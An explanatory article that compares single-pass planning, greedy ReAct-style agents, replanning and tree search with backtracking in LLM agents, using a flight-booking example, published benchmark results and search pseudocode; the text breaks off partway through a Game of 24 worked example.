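# Single-pass planning and tree search with backtracking in LLM agents: when search helps and what it costs

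## What planning in one pass and planning by search mean

An LLM agent is a program that runs a large language model (LLM) in a loop with an environment, such as a website, a code repository or a simulated household. The model reads a description of the current situation, chooses an action and sees the result, repeating this until the agent finishes the task or reaches a limit. Planning turns a goal into a course of action. An agent can plan in a single pass, writing out all the steps and then carrying them out. It can also plan by search, exploring several courses of action, scoring them, and returning to an earlier point when one goes badly. Many agents do something in between, and the literature has no settled names for the variants.

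Search is the older idea. From the 1950s on, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon described problem solving as search through a problem space, a tree in which each node is a partial solution and each branch is an operation that changes it. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to language models, and in the same year other researchers extended it to agents that act in an environment.

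### States, actions and evaluators

Suppose an agent must get a traveller to a town for one night on a budget of €400. The only hotel costs €140. The last bus from the airport leaves at 22:45 and costs €10. After that, the only option is a taxi, which costs €120. The airline sells three non-refundable flights.

| Flight | Fare | Lands | Cheapest transfer | Total with hotel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
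| A | €150 | 23:30 | taxi, €120 | €410 |
| B | €210 | 18:00 | bus, €10 | €360 |
| C | €290 | 12:00 | bus, €10 | €440 |

Passengers on B and C could also take the taxi, so there are five complete bookings. Only B with the bus fits the budget. The agent gathers the information in this table from three pages, normally reading the fares first, then the hotel, then the bus timetable.

A *state* is a point that a plan or environment has reached, from which several actions may follow. "Flight A bought, €250 left, no hotel yet" is a state. An *action* leads from one state to the next, and a *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions. The *horizon* is the number of dependent steps the task requires, which is three here.

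An agent rarely sees the whole state. In web navigation, for example, it observes a page, while part of the state may be in the site's private database (Li, 2025, *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search*). Most agents therefore choose actions based on a record of what has happened so far. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) defines this record, the *context*, as cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), where each o is an observation and each a is an action. The agent's policy π(aₜ | cₜ) then gives the next action based on the context.

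Sharon (2026) notes in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* that two different sequences of steps can lead to the same situation in the world. Booking flight B and then the hotel leaves the traveller in the same situation as booking the hotel and then flight B. A search program that uses the record of steps as the state will count these as two states, and may spend extra computation exploring both.

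An *evaluator* is whatever scores a state or a plan. It can be a rule, a trained model, or an LLM prompted for a rating, and papers also call it a value function, a discriminator or a reward model. For the booking, "money left" is a crude evaluator. Sharon distinguishes the evaluator from the *goal test*, which determines only whether a trajectory solves the task. The goal test for the booking adds up the prices, compares the total with €400 and checks that the traveller reaches the hotel. That makes it an *exact checker*, an evaluator that makes no errors on the property it tests.

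### Four designs on the same task

A *single-pass plan* is a complete plan that the model generates once and the agent then carries out without considering alternatives. Suppose the plan is to buy the cheapest flight, book the hotel and take the bus. The agent buys flight A, books the hotel and looks for a bus at 23:30. There is none, €110 is left, and the plan has no further step. The plan was sensible given the information the model had when it generated it. With the fares and the timetable in the prompt, the model might have calculated the costs and chosen flight B from the start. A reasoning model (one trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers) might have tried and rejected several itineraries within that single pass.

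In single-pass planning, the program that runs the plan has to enforce it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two arrangements. In the first, a step-by-step agent receives the plan as extra text in its context, and nothing forces the agent to follow it. In the second, which the paper calls "predefined" planning, the program takes the agent through the steps as written and allows no replanning. Only the second is single-pass planning in the strict sense, although many systems advertised as "plan first" use the first arrangement.

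A *greedy agent* takes the action that looks best at each step and never returns to an earlier choice. ReAct is the usual pattern. The model produces actions, which query or change the environment, and "thoughts", which are added to the context but don't affect the environment. On the booking task, a greedy agent buys A because it is cheapest, books the hotel and then opens the timetable. Unlike the agent with the fixed plan, it can respond to what it reads there. It tries to book the taxi, but the taxi costs €120 and it has only €110.

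"Greedy" describes the agent's control flow rather than the quality of the model's thinking. The model can write and revise a plan in its thoughts, and a careful model may notice before paying that 23:30 is late, check the bus, and buy flight B. But as Li observes of ReAct-style agents, the reasoning text may sketch several future steps while the agent uses only the immediate action. The program doesn't save flights B and C as points it can return to.

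An agent that *replans* has an explicit plan and rewrites it when a step fails. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) includes a prompt for this. The model receives the history and the failure, assesses whether the old plan can be saved, and then chooses between a new plan and one that continues from the last successful action. Choosing a new plan is not in itself backtracking, because it discards the old plan but leaves the website as the earlier clicks left it, unless something else resets it.

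In the booking example, suppose the hotel allows free cancellation, so the replanning agent gets its €140 back and has €250 to spend. The taxi and the hotel together cost €260, and flight B would leave only €40 for a €140 room. No new plan works, because €150 is already spent. If the taxi had cost €100, replanning would have been enough, at €390 in total. Replanning can succeed when a good continuation still exists from the agent's current state, as it does on many everyday tasks.

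*Tree search* explores several continuations from a state, scores them, and decides which to extend next. Looking at pages spends no money, so the agent can lay out the three flights as branches from the starting state before it buys anything. With "money left" as the evaluator, A scores 250, B 190 and C 110, so the agent extends A first. Adding the hotel lowers that branch's score to 110, and adding the taxi lowers it to −10. The agent then *backtracks*, which means it abandons the current branch and resumes from an earlier state. Here it returns to the starting state and extends B, which has the next-highest score. The hotel leaves 50 and the bus leaves 40. The goal test passes, and the agent pays for the trip without ever extending C.

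The evaluator was wrong about A, and the search recovered because B was still available. *Lookahead*, judging an action by the later states it leads to, would have avoided the detour through A. If the agent scores each flight by the best booking that can still follow from it, A gets −10, B gets 40 and C gets −40. A *rollout* is a single continuation run forward to estimate such a score.

Three numbers describe the size of a search tree: *k*, the number of candidate actions per state (three flights at the start); *d*, the depth (three steps); and *b*, the beam width, which is the number of states the search keeps at each level. If b is too small, searching may not help. With b = 1 and the "money left" score, the search keeps A, discards B and C, and ends up where the greedy agent did, though it hasn't spent any money. With b = 2, it keeps both A and B and finds the good booking without backtracking.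 So an agent can explore alternatives in parallel as well as by going back to them. A *search budget* limits the whole search by states expanded, tokens generated, model calls or time.

The designer decides what counts as one step. Sharon allows a step in a planning task to be one action or a sequence of related actions. In *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a node usually stands for many turns of work, such as a whole attempt at fixing a bug.

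Search designs also differ in whether an ordinary program or the LLM chooses which node to explore next. In Sharon's account, the program keeps the tree and makes that choice, while the LLM proposes steps and sometimes scores them. In TreeFlex, the LLM reads a short summary of every saved state, picks one to resume, and gives an instruction for what to do there. TreeFlex has no fixed order of exploration and doesn't score each node, but it is still tree search because the agent can resume any saved state.

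### Other names for the same things

A system described as using "search" does not necessarily do any of this. Oota and colleagues use the word for a mode in which the model writes up to four candidate plans, the agent executes each one separately from a reset environment, and an LLM judge picks the best resulting trajectory. That is closer to *repeated sampling* (running an agent several times independently and keeping one result) with *re-ranking* (an evaluator scores the finished attempts and picks one). On the booking task, the agent would book several full trips, each in a fresh copy of the site, and the judge would compare them. If every attempt begins with flight A, none of the results will be good, and no attempt can resume from halfway through another. The method may still work well, but it needs an environment that the agent can reset to the start, whereas backtracking needs one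 that can return to points in the middle.

The meaning of "planning" also varies between papers. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) classifies ReAct as a planning method, under "progressive decomposition", because it interleaves planning with execution. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reserves "planning" for the use of a search algorithm, so its comparison of methods marks ReAct as having none. A claim about whether planning helps can therefore mean quite different things in two papers about the same agent.

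In hierarchical planning, an orchestrator splits the task into subgoals and hands them to workers. The term describes how the work is divided, so each worker could still follow a fixed plan, act greedily, replan or search.

### Where the search takes place

The booking search was safe because the agent could explore before paying. Whether an agent can do that depends on whether its states exist in text, in a simulated world, or in the real environment.

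When the states are pieces of text, such as partial lines of reasoning, going back takes almost no work. Zhou and colleagues observe that Monte Carlo tree search, a standard search algorithm, normally needs a model of the environment that can undo earlier steps, which is a strong requirement. Many language tasks don't have this requirement, because the program can copy the earlier text back into the prompt and the model continues from there. But text search can use only the information already in the text and the model. For example, an agent that has never opened the bus timetable can't learn when the last bus leaves by writing more itineraries.

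Search in a simulated world also requires predicting what each action would do. In RAP (reasoning via planning), a 2023 method, the same LLM proposes actions and serves as the *world model*, which predicts the state that follows. The search can still undo any action, since nothing outside the computer has changed, but its predictions may be wrong. If the model wrongly predicts a bus at 23:45, the search will choose flight A at an apparent total of €300, and the traveller will discover the mistake at the airport. Zhou and colleagues therefore see RAP as limited to tasks in which the LLM can predict states accurately. Li adds that a predictive model is of limited use where outcomes follow fixed rules or actions are easy to reverse, because the agent can often just try the action.

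Language Agent Tree Search, a method from Zhou and colleagues, tries candidate actions in the real environment and builds its tree from the resulting observations, so it needs no world model. The agent must be able to return to earlier states, however, and Zhou and colleagues use the method only on tasks where this is feasible. On the booking site, a live search can open and close pages freely, but it can't buy flight A as a test because it can't undo the purchase.

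How much an agent can undo depends on the task. Li classes reasoning in text and code generation as reversible, and goal-directed conversation with a person as irreversible. Web navigation, household tasks and tasks that require tools are classed as "maybe" because some actions, such as looking something up, are harmless, while others, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

Even when an earlier state is recoverable, backtracking has to restore both the model's context and the environment. A greedy agent that presses "back" in the browser restores at most the environment, because the failed attempt stays in its context and is included in every later call to the model. In Li and colleagues' TreeFlex, each node stores both. For software tasks, a node holds the context along its path and a snapshot of the code repository. For research tasks over a fixed collection of documents, the environment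 part is empty, because reading a document changes nothing and the agent can fetch it again. On a task like the booking, restoring only the context would be more dangerous than restoring only the environment, because the model would resume with a record of €400 and no flight when €150 had already been charged to the card.

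## Does the task punish early mistakes?

The greedy agent in the booking example failed at its first step, when it bought flight A. Nothing looked wrong until it opened the bus timetable, and by then it couldn't get the €150 back. The agent could have managed without tree search if it rarely picked a bad flight, if the airline gave refunds, or if the fares page showed the last bus beside each landing time. Whether an agent needs tree search therefore depends partly on how often its steps go wrong, whether later steps can repair an error, and whether the harm shows while there is still time to act on it.

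### How errors compound

If every error is fatal, an agent that gets each step right with probability p finishes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. At 95% reliability per step, it finishes a 20-step task 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The task length at which it succeeds with probability s is H = ln s / ln p. For a 50% success rate, H is about 13 steps when each step is 95% reliable, 69 at 99%, and 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) concludes from this relation that once steps are already reliable, a small further gain makes much longer tasks possible. A more reliable model may therefore remove the problem that search was meant to solve.

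If the agent notices 80% of its errors and retries each of those steps once, again with a 95% chance of success, each step succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.988, and the 20-step task succeeds about 79% of the time. The agent is only reading an error message and trying again, which isn't search because it has no saved states or scored alternatives. Retrying only works if the failed attempt did no damage, which is true of mistyping a command but not of booking the wrong non-refundable flight.

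Both figures are based on the assumptions that every step is equally reliable and that an error at one step doesn't change the odds at the next. The 36% figure is also based on the assumption that the agent can't recover from an error. None of these assumptions holds for real agents.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, analysed the mistakes in 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In software engineering, the agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Errors therefore cluster, which changes how many runs are error-free. An agent with exactly the software engineering rates would get about 4.8% of its steps wrong overall. If those errors were independent, 37% of 20-step runs would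 contain none. Because they cluster, 54% would contain none, and the runs that do go wrong would contain more errors each. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-horizon agents, treats independent compounding as a useful null model and describes real outcomes as mostly either fine or badly derailed.

The assumption that agents notice and retry 80% of errors is generous. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents solved the task after a first mistake only 30.5% of the time, and in 38.5% of cases they never noticed the mistake. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, recovered from only 18.74% of its erroneous steps on multi-turn tool-use tasks. With that rate in place of the 80%, the 20-step task in the calculation above would succeed about 43% of the time, not much better than with no repair.

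How well an agent recovers from errors depends heavily on its environment. The software agents failed to notice the error through their own reasoning in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time because failing tests or crash reports revealed it. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of their tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute this difference to the feedback each environment provides, and they found the same pattern of failure in all four agent frameworks they examined.

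### Do long tasks get safer as they go on?

The compounding formula has a continuous version. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that agents have a constant *hazard rate*, meaning that an agent's chance of failing in the next stretch of work is the same however much it has already done. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length (measured by how long a human would need) at which it succeeds half the time. On a task four times that long, it would succeed 0.5⁴ of the time, or about 6%.

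Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve. In Hamilton's model, an agent with half-life h succeeds on a task of length t with probability 0.5 raised to the power (t/h)ᵏ, where k is a shape parameter, not the number of candidate actions. Ord's original model is the case k = 1, but the fitted values cluster around 0.6. With k = 0.6, the agent succeeds 20% of the time instead of 6% on a task four times as long as its half-life, and 74% instead of 84% on a task a quarter as long.

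Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that this kind of data can't show whether an agent becomes less likely to fail after its early steps, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. For example, suppose that half of all tasks have 99% reliable steps and half have 90% reliable steps. On average, 20-step tasks succeed 47% of the time. The simple formula would predict 0.47², or 22%, for 40-step tasks, but the true average is 34%. The average is higher because the runs that get through the first 20 steps are mostly on easy tasks, even though no task becomes safer as the agent works through it.

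Zhao also tested whether the same steps get harder when the task is longer. Qwen3-8B worked through arithmetic chains of either 24 steps or 48 steps, with the same first 24 in both. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs on the short version and 573 of 800 on the long one. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt explained the largest part of the drop. The task is artificial, but a second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a bigger drop. The formula may therefore give too high an answer for long tasks if it uses step reliability measured on short ones.

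### Whether the harm shows in time

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an LLM annotator to trace 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems to the original faults. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

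The record often contained the warning, so an evaluator that read all of it might have abandoned the branch early. But restoring the agent's state to just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have repeated. Backtracking needs a different action to try as well as an earlier state to return to. The sample contains only failed runs, so it can't show how often an early fault does no harm.

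Rahman and colleagues found that 84.1% of failed runs in software engineering and computer use ended on a step that looked correct, so an evaluator that looks only at the latest step would do badly on these tasks.

Lookahead helps most when the harm from a mistake becomes visible a few steps later. If the harm is visible immediately and the agent can undo it, a greedy agent can correct itself. If it becomes visible only at the end, the search must run every branch to the end before it can compare them, which is close to making several complete attempts. The booking example falls between these two cases because the problem with flight A appears two steps after the purchase.

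### Myopic traps on knowledge graphs

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how often agents make early choices of this kind and whether search prevents them. They used knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities. To find the currency of the country where a person was born, an agent starts at the person, follows a link to a city, another to a country, and a third to a currency. Following a link is one action, and the number of links is the horizon.

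The researchers gave the agent a part of the graph that was certain to contain a path to the answer. Every move had a fixed, known result, so failures had to come from the agent's choices. They used three sets of questions: WebQSP, which mostly needs one or two links, CWQ (ComplexWebQuestions), which typically needs two to four, and GrailQA, which combines relations in more complex ways. They compared four ways of choosing the next link:

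- *Single step* is a greedy agent that takes the link with the best immediate score.
- *Beam search* keeps the eight partial paths with the highest total of step scores.
- *Lookahead* plays each candidate link two steps forward, choosing greedily after the first, and takes the link with the best total.
- *FLARE* (Future-aware LookAhead with Reward Estimation), the researchers' own method, uses Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move it simulates 16 paths of up to three steps, considering at most eight links per state. An LLM scores whole paths by comparing them, and each score feeds into the estimated value of every link on that path. The agent takes the best first link and then plans again from the new state.

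A *myopic trap* is an action that looks good immediately but leads to a bad outcome. Wang and colleagues identified traps without running any agent. They counted a first move as a trap if it ranked among the best by immediate score but either made the answer unreachable or made the route to it much longer than an alternative would have. Every question also had to have at least one first move that was not a trap and led to the answer.

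| Measure | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Reaches the answer after a first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

An error here is a move that leaves every optimal path. Greedy agents usually made one within two moves and almost never recovered. The compared strategies performed equally well when the researchers forced a correct first move, and all of them failed when the researchers forced them into a trap. Much of the benefit of looking ahead on these tasks therefore came from the first decision. Even with FLARE, about 70% of runs that made an error never reached the answer.

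The researchers tested every strategy with four models inside two existing agent frameworks, Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph. The percentages of CWQ questions answered correctly were as follows.

| Framework and model | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think-on-Graph, LLaMA 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 51.3 | 52.7 | 58.1 |
| Think-on-Graph, LLaMA 3.1 70B | 50.5 | 53.7 | 56.5 | 63.2 |
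| Think-on-Graph, GPT-4o-mini | 51.9 | 58.9 | 60.0 | 69.9 |
| Think-on-Graph, GPT-4o | 58.2 | 63.5 | 65.8 | 73.6 |
| Plan-on-Graph, LLaMA 3.1 8B | 65.8 | 66.7 | 71.7 | 73.9 |
| Plan-on-Graph, LLaMA 3.1 70B | 69.7 | 72.1 | 75.6 | 79.1 |
| Plan-on-Graph, GPT-4o-mini | 66.7 | 68.7 | 75.0 | 77.6 |
| Plan-on-Graph, GPT-4o | 68.6 | 71.3 | 74.7 | 78.8 |
| Average | 59.8 | 63.3 | 66.5 | 71.8 |

The averages followed the same order on the other two sets. From single step to FLARE, they were 78.2, 81.8, 84.7 and 89.9 on WebQSP, and 76.5, 79.0, 81.6 and 87.8 on GrailQA. In five of the six combinations of framework and question set, LLaMA 8B with FLARE beat GPT-4o choosing greedily. In the sixth, Think-on-Graph on CWQ, it scored 0.1 points lower.

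All four models date from mid-2024, and none is a reasoning model. A current reasoning model may consider several routes in its own text before it names a link, so the gap between greedy choice and search could be smaller today, though these results can't show whether it is.

### What the trap rates leave unexplained

Beam search fell into traps more often than the greedy agent, but it answered more questions correctly with every model, in both frameworks and on all three question sets. This is probably because the trap rate counts only the first move. Ranking paths by the sum of their immediate scores puts an attractive but bad first move at the top, but beam search also keeps seven other paths, one of which may reach the answer. It also recovered from errors about twice as often.

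Greedy agents may also fail far fewer than 56% of tasks even when their trap rate is 56%. On WebQSP, the greedy agent took a trap 51.8% of the time. If that rate covered every question and every trap were fatal, accuracy could not exceed 48.2%, but the agent scored between 73.8% and 81.4%, depending on the model and framework. Either some traps only lengthened the route, which the definition allows, or the rate applies to a selected group of questions. In the first case, the finding that a forced trap always led to failure must come from the harsher traps.

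On GrailQA, lookahead took traps 27.1% of the time and beam search 73.5%, but within Think-on-Graph, beam search scored slightly higher with all four models. An agent can reach the answer by avoiding bad first moves or by keeping more paths open.

The experiment also doesn't show how much of FLARE's 5-to-6-point lead over lookahead comes from its search method and how much from its evaluator. Lookahead adds up step scores along one greedy continuation, while FLARE searches more widely and has an LLM compare whole paths with each other.

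The researchers also plotted accuracy against total tokens. Extra tokens barely improved the greedy agent's accuracy. Beam search and lookahead improved at first and then levelled off, while FLARE kept improving and was more accurate at comparable token budgets. Much of FLARE's efficiency came from *action pruning*, in which an LLM selects up to eight links to consider in each state. On LLaMA 8B with Think-on-Graph, averaged over the three question sets, full FLARE scored 74.9% using 21,000 tokens. Without pruning, it needed 61,000 tokens to reach a similar score of 75.4%. An unpruned version that used 15,000 tokens scored 69.5%, though part of that drop may come from using fewer tokens. FLARE also reuses the scores of similar paths it has already judged. Without this memory, it needed 34,000 tokens to score 74.6%, and it scored 72.7% when held to 22,000.

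Wang and colleagues read 50 failed runs for each method and question set. Greedy and beam search mostly failed because of short-sighted early moves. FLARE's search reduced this kind of failure, and its failed runs more often looped or stopped before reaching the answer, which looking further ahead doesn't address.

### What the three propositions prove

Wang and colleagues support the experiments with three propositions about agents that choose actions by a step score. The booking example illustrates all three. Suppose the agent scores each flight by the money left after buying it, so A scores higher than B, and the only reward is M, for reaching the hotel.

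The first proposition is that a greedy choice can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose each flight can lead to only one outcome. Flight A leaves the traveller stranded, with reward 0, and flight B gets the traveller to the hotel, with reward M. The greedy agent buys A and loses M, which can be arbitrarily large.

Second, a wider beam doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the beam has width 8 and the airline sells flight B along with nine cheap flights that land after the last bus. All nine score higher than B, so eight of them fill the beam and B drops out before the search reaches any reward. A beam of width 10 would have kept B, but with more cheap late flights B would drop out again. For every width there is an environment in which the beam fails, but the proposition does not provide one environment in which every width fails. In any particular booking, a beam as wide as the list of flights discards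 nothing at the first step.

Third, one step of lookahead can be enough. In the two-flight example, an agent that simulates the forced continuation before buying finds 0 after A and M after B, so it buys B. Any agent that relies only on the step score still buys A.

These are worst-case results, each using an environment built so that the score ranks the actions wrongly. Wang and colleagues state that they don't assume the score reflects future reward, and the conclusion depends on this. Let Q*(s, a) be the greatest total reward the agent can still collect if it takes action a in state s. This equals the immediate reward plus the best Q* available in the next state. If the agent's score is exactly Q*, the top-scoring action at every step keeps the best possible total within reach, so a greedy agent collects that total without searching. In the booking example, the lookahead scores for the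 three flights were −10, 40 and −40, so a greedy agent using them would buy B.

The propositions show that an agent with a short-sighted score can fail badly, and that seeing the consequences can prevent this. They don't show that step-by-step reasoning must be short-sighted, though the paper treats the two as the same. A model that writes "23:30 is after the last bus" before choosing a flight is already considering a later consequence. Experiments are needed to tell whether an LLM's judgement of the next step is closer to "money left" or to Q*, and the answer will vary by model and task.

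The third proposition also depends on what counts as one step. Its proof adds two rewards, one for the flight and one for the move after it. In an appendix, the same researchers define lookahead of depth k as adding up k rewards. By that definition, a depth of 1 would count only the reward for the flight, so both flights would score 0 and the tie would go to A. The agent would need a depth of 2 to count the reward for the next move as well.

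Lookahead helps only if it reaches the consequence of a choice. In the full booking, an agent looking two steps ahead, at the flight and the hotel, would have €110 left with A and €50 with B, so it would still buy A. The problem appears only at the third step, the transfer. The appendix derives a general bound by placing each reward one step beyond what the agent can see. In a task of H steps, an agent with lookahead of depth k can then miss ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋ rewards, each as large as any the environment offers. With 20 steps and a depth of 2, it can miss six.

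### Tasks where a greedy agent is enough

Wang and colleagues also tested the strategies on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation where an agent must, for example, find a bowl, clean it and put it in a cabinet. The prompted and search-based agents used GPT-4o-mini and attempted 200 tasks.

| Agent | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| ReAct | 61.3% |
| Reflexion (ReAct-style, with written self-criticism) | 64.2% |
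| ReAct with beam search | 66.7% |
| ReAct with Monte Carlo tree search | 73.5% |
| Trained policy that reasons before acting, no tree search | 77.4% |
| ReAct with FLARE | 77.8% |

FLARE's first place rests on a lead of 0.4 points, which is less than one task out of 200, and the sampling error on each figure is about three points. That lead is too small to support the paper's claim that an agent needs explicit planning. The results do support the conclusion that search helped this prompted model considerably, and that reinforcement learning took an agent to the same level with no tree search when it acts.

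Later trained agents have scored well above both. In *Depth Before Breadth*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to 96.1% on ALFWorld and a 1.5-billion-parameter version to 90.1%. Neither model searches while it acts. Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable because the set-ups differ. For example, Du and colleagues report 48.0% for a prompted GPT-4o, while Wang and colleagues report 61.3% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini as a ReAct agent. Even so, search could raise the 7B model's score by at most 3.9 percentage points.

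Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, show why early mistakes do little harm in ALFWorld. They wrote a short script, with no language model, that visits cabinets, shelves and other places in a fixed order based on where each kind of object tended to be in the training games. At each stop it checks only whether the object is there, and once it finds the object, it runs a fixed routine for the task. The script solved all 134 unseen games, in 9.7 steps on average, without ever comparing plans or returning to an earlier state. If it looks in the wrong cabinet, it uses up one of the 50 allowed steps and moves on to the next place.

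Chen and Chen then changed the games so that each time the script tried to take, clean or place something, the action failed 30% of the time and left the household unchanged. Success fell to 33.6%, about what the compounding formula gives for three such actions in a row (0.7³ is 34%). Adding one rule, to repeat any action that produced the message "Nothing happens," brought success back to 100% and added fewer than two steps per game.

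A trained 7B agent in the same experiment almost never made that check, repeating a silently failed action in only 13 of 403 cases. Yet its success rate fell only from 91.8% to 87.3%, because it went back and fixed the failure when its next action turned out to be impossible. The delay added 7.4 steps per game but seldom lost the game, since the agent could still repair anything it had done in the meantime.

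## How the search algorithms work

Search algorithms give an agent a way to keep alternatives available and a rule for choosing among them, which it needs when an early mistake does lasting harm. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) traces breadth-first search to Moore in 1959, depth-first search to Tarjan in 1972, and Monte Carlo tree search to Coulom in 2006. Classical programs used hand-written rules to list the possible moves, whereas in the methods below a language model proposes the moves and usually scores the results.

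Game of 24 is a number puzzle small enough to follow by hand. The player must make 24 from four numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number once. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one answer is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). Each step replaces two numbers with their result, so every solution takes three steps, and the remaining numbers describe the state.

If the player always subtracts the smaller number from the larger, each pair of numbers gives at most five results, so there are 30 possible first steps, 450 states after the second step and 2,250 complete expressions. Only four of the 30 first steps can lead to 24: 10 − 4, 13 − 9, 9 + 10 and 13 − 10.

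### Four choices in any search

Yao and colleagues divide the design of a search into four choices: how large each step is, how the model proposes steps, how the evaluator scores states, and which state the program extends next.

Tree of Thoughts calls a step a "thought". A thought should be small enough for the model to produce varied and promising candidates, but big enough for the evaluator to judge. A single token is usually too small to judge, and a whole book is too big to generate well. In the paper's experiments, a thought was one equation in Game of 24, one word in a crossword, and a short plan in a writing task.

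In searches with the largest nodes, each node is a complete solution and each branch is a revision of it. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls these "terminal-state nodes". Sharon notes that they let the model criticise the whole answer, but that revising a fundamentally flawed draft rarely leads to a very different one.

In classical search, a rule lists every legal move, whereas a language model proposes only a few candidate steps and may propose different ones if asked again. It can generate k candidates in separate calls or list several in one call. Yao and colleagues used separate calls for long steps, such as plans. They used lists for short steps, such as equations, because a model is less likely to repeat proposals already in its context. Sharon warns that lists often contain variations on a few likely ideas, so avoiding exact repeats doesn't guarantee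 variety.

Even with a perfect evaluator, the search can't choose a step that the model never proposes. *Heuristic Classification of Thoughts Prompting (HCoT)* (2026) gives the chance of missing every good step as (1 − p)ᵏ, where k is the number of independent samples and p is the probability that any one of them is good. If p is 5% and k is 5, the model misses every good step 77% of the time.

The evaluator can score each state separately or compare several. In Game of 24, Yao and colleagues asked GPT-4 three times whether each state was "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". GPT-4 tried a few quick combinations and applied rules of thumb, for example that 1, 2 and 3 are too small to reach 24. For the writing task, GPT-4 voted for the best of five candidates. Sharon points out that a vote ranks only the candidates being compared, so the program can't use it to rank states from different parts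 of the tree.

The choice of which state to extend next is what distinguishes the algorithms below.

### Breadth-first search and beam search

Breadth-first search extends states in the order in which it found them, so it finishes each level of the tree before starting the next.

```
queue = [start]
while queue is not empty:
    state = remove the oldest state from queue
    if state passes the goal test: return state
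    add all proposed successors of state to the end of queue
```

Breadth-first search never drops a state, so it finds a solution with the fewest steps if the model proposes the right steps and the budget doesn't run out first. But the tree grows quickly: with five candidates per state, a three-step tree has 155 states below the start, and a ten-step tree has about 12 million. On the puzzle above, a search that considered every possible step and stopped after 100 states would cover the start, all 30 first-level states and 69 of the 450 second-level states, without reaching a complete expression.

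Beam search avoids this growth by keeping only the best b states at each level.

```
kept = [start]
repeat d times:
    candidates = all proposed successors of the states in kept
    score every candidate
    kept = the b candidates with the highest scores
return the best state in kept
```

If the program generates five candidates per state and keeps the top b = 5 at each step, ten steps produce 230 candidates instead of 12 million. However, the program deletes every candidate outside the top b and cannot return to it later.

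The algorithm that Yao and colleagues call "breadth-first search" is a beam search. Sharon classifies it that way because their pseudocode keeps the b highest-scoring states at each step. The Game of 24 search in *Tree of Thoughts* never backtracks, and it looks ahead only when GPT-4 tries out combinations while scoring a state, although the paper is known for both techniques.

Results reported for "Tree of Thoughts with breadth-first search" can come from different algorithms. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in Turkish Large Language Models with Search-Based Inference* (2026) also describes an algorithm called "ToT-BFS", but that one uses a real queue and discards nothing until it reaches its iteration limit.

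### Depth-first search

Depth-first search follows one path until it succeeds or gets stuck, then returns to the most recent state with an untried alternative.

```
search(state):
    if state passes the goal test: return state
    for each proposed successor, highest score first:
        if its score is above the threshold:
            result = search(successor)
            if result is a solution: return result
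    return "nothing found here"
```

The program needs to store only the current path and the untried alternatives along it. Without a threshold, the search eventually tries every proposed step, but it can use its whole budget below one bad early choice. An optional threshold makes it abandon any state that the evaluator scores too low. The search then leaves bad branches sooner, but it can't return to a state that was wrongly scored below the threshold.

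The booking search in the first section worked this way. It followed flight A until the money ran out, then went back and tried flight B.

### One puzzle, searched both ways

Suppose the model proposes five first steps for 4, 9, 10 and 13. The evaluator rates each resulting state three times, giving 2 points for "sure", 1 for "maybe" and 0 for "impossible". The scores are invented, and the last column comes from checking every continuation.

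| First step | Numbers left | Score out of 6 | Can still reach 24? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 9 = 36 | 10, 13, 36 | 5 | No |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | 4 | Yes |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | 3 | No |
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | 2 | Yes |
| 9 + 10 = 19 | 4, 13, 19 | 1 | Yes |

Beam search with b = 2 keeps the first two states and deletes the other three, two of which could have led to a solution. It then extends the two it kept.

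| Extended state | Second step | Numbers left | Score out of 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 13, 36 | 36 − 10 = 26 | 13, 26 | 0 |
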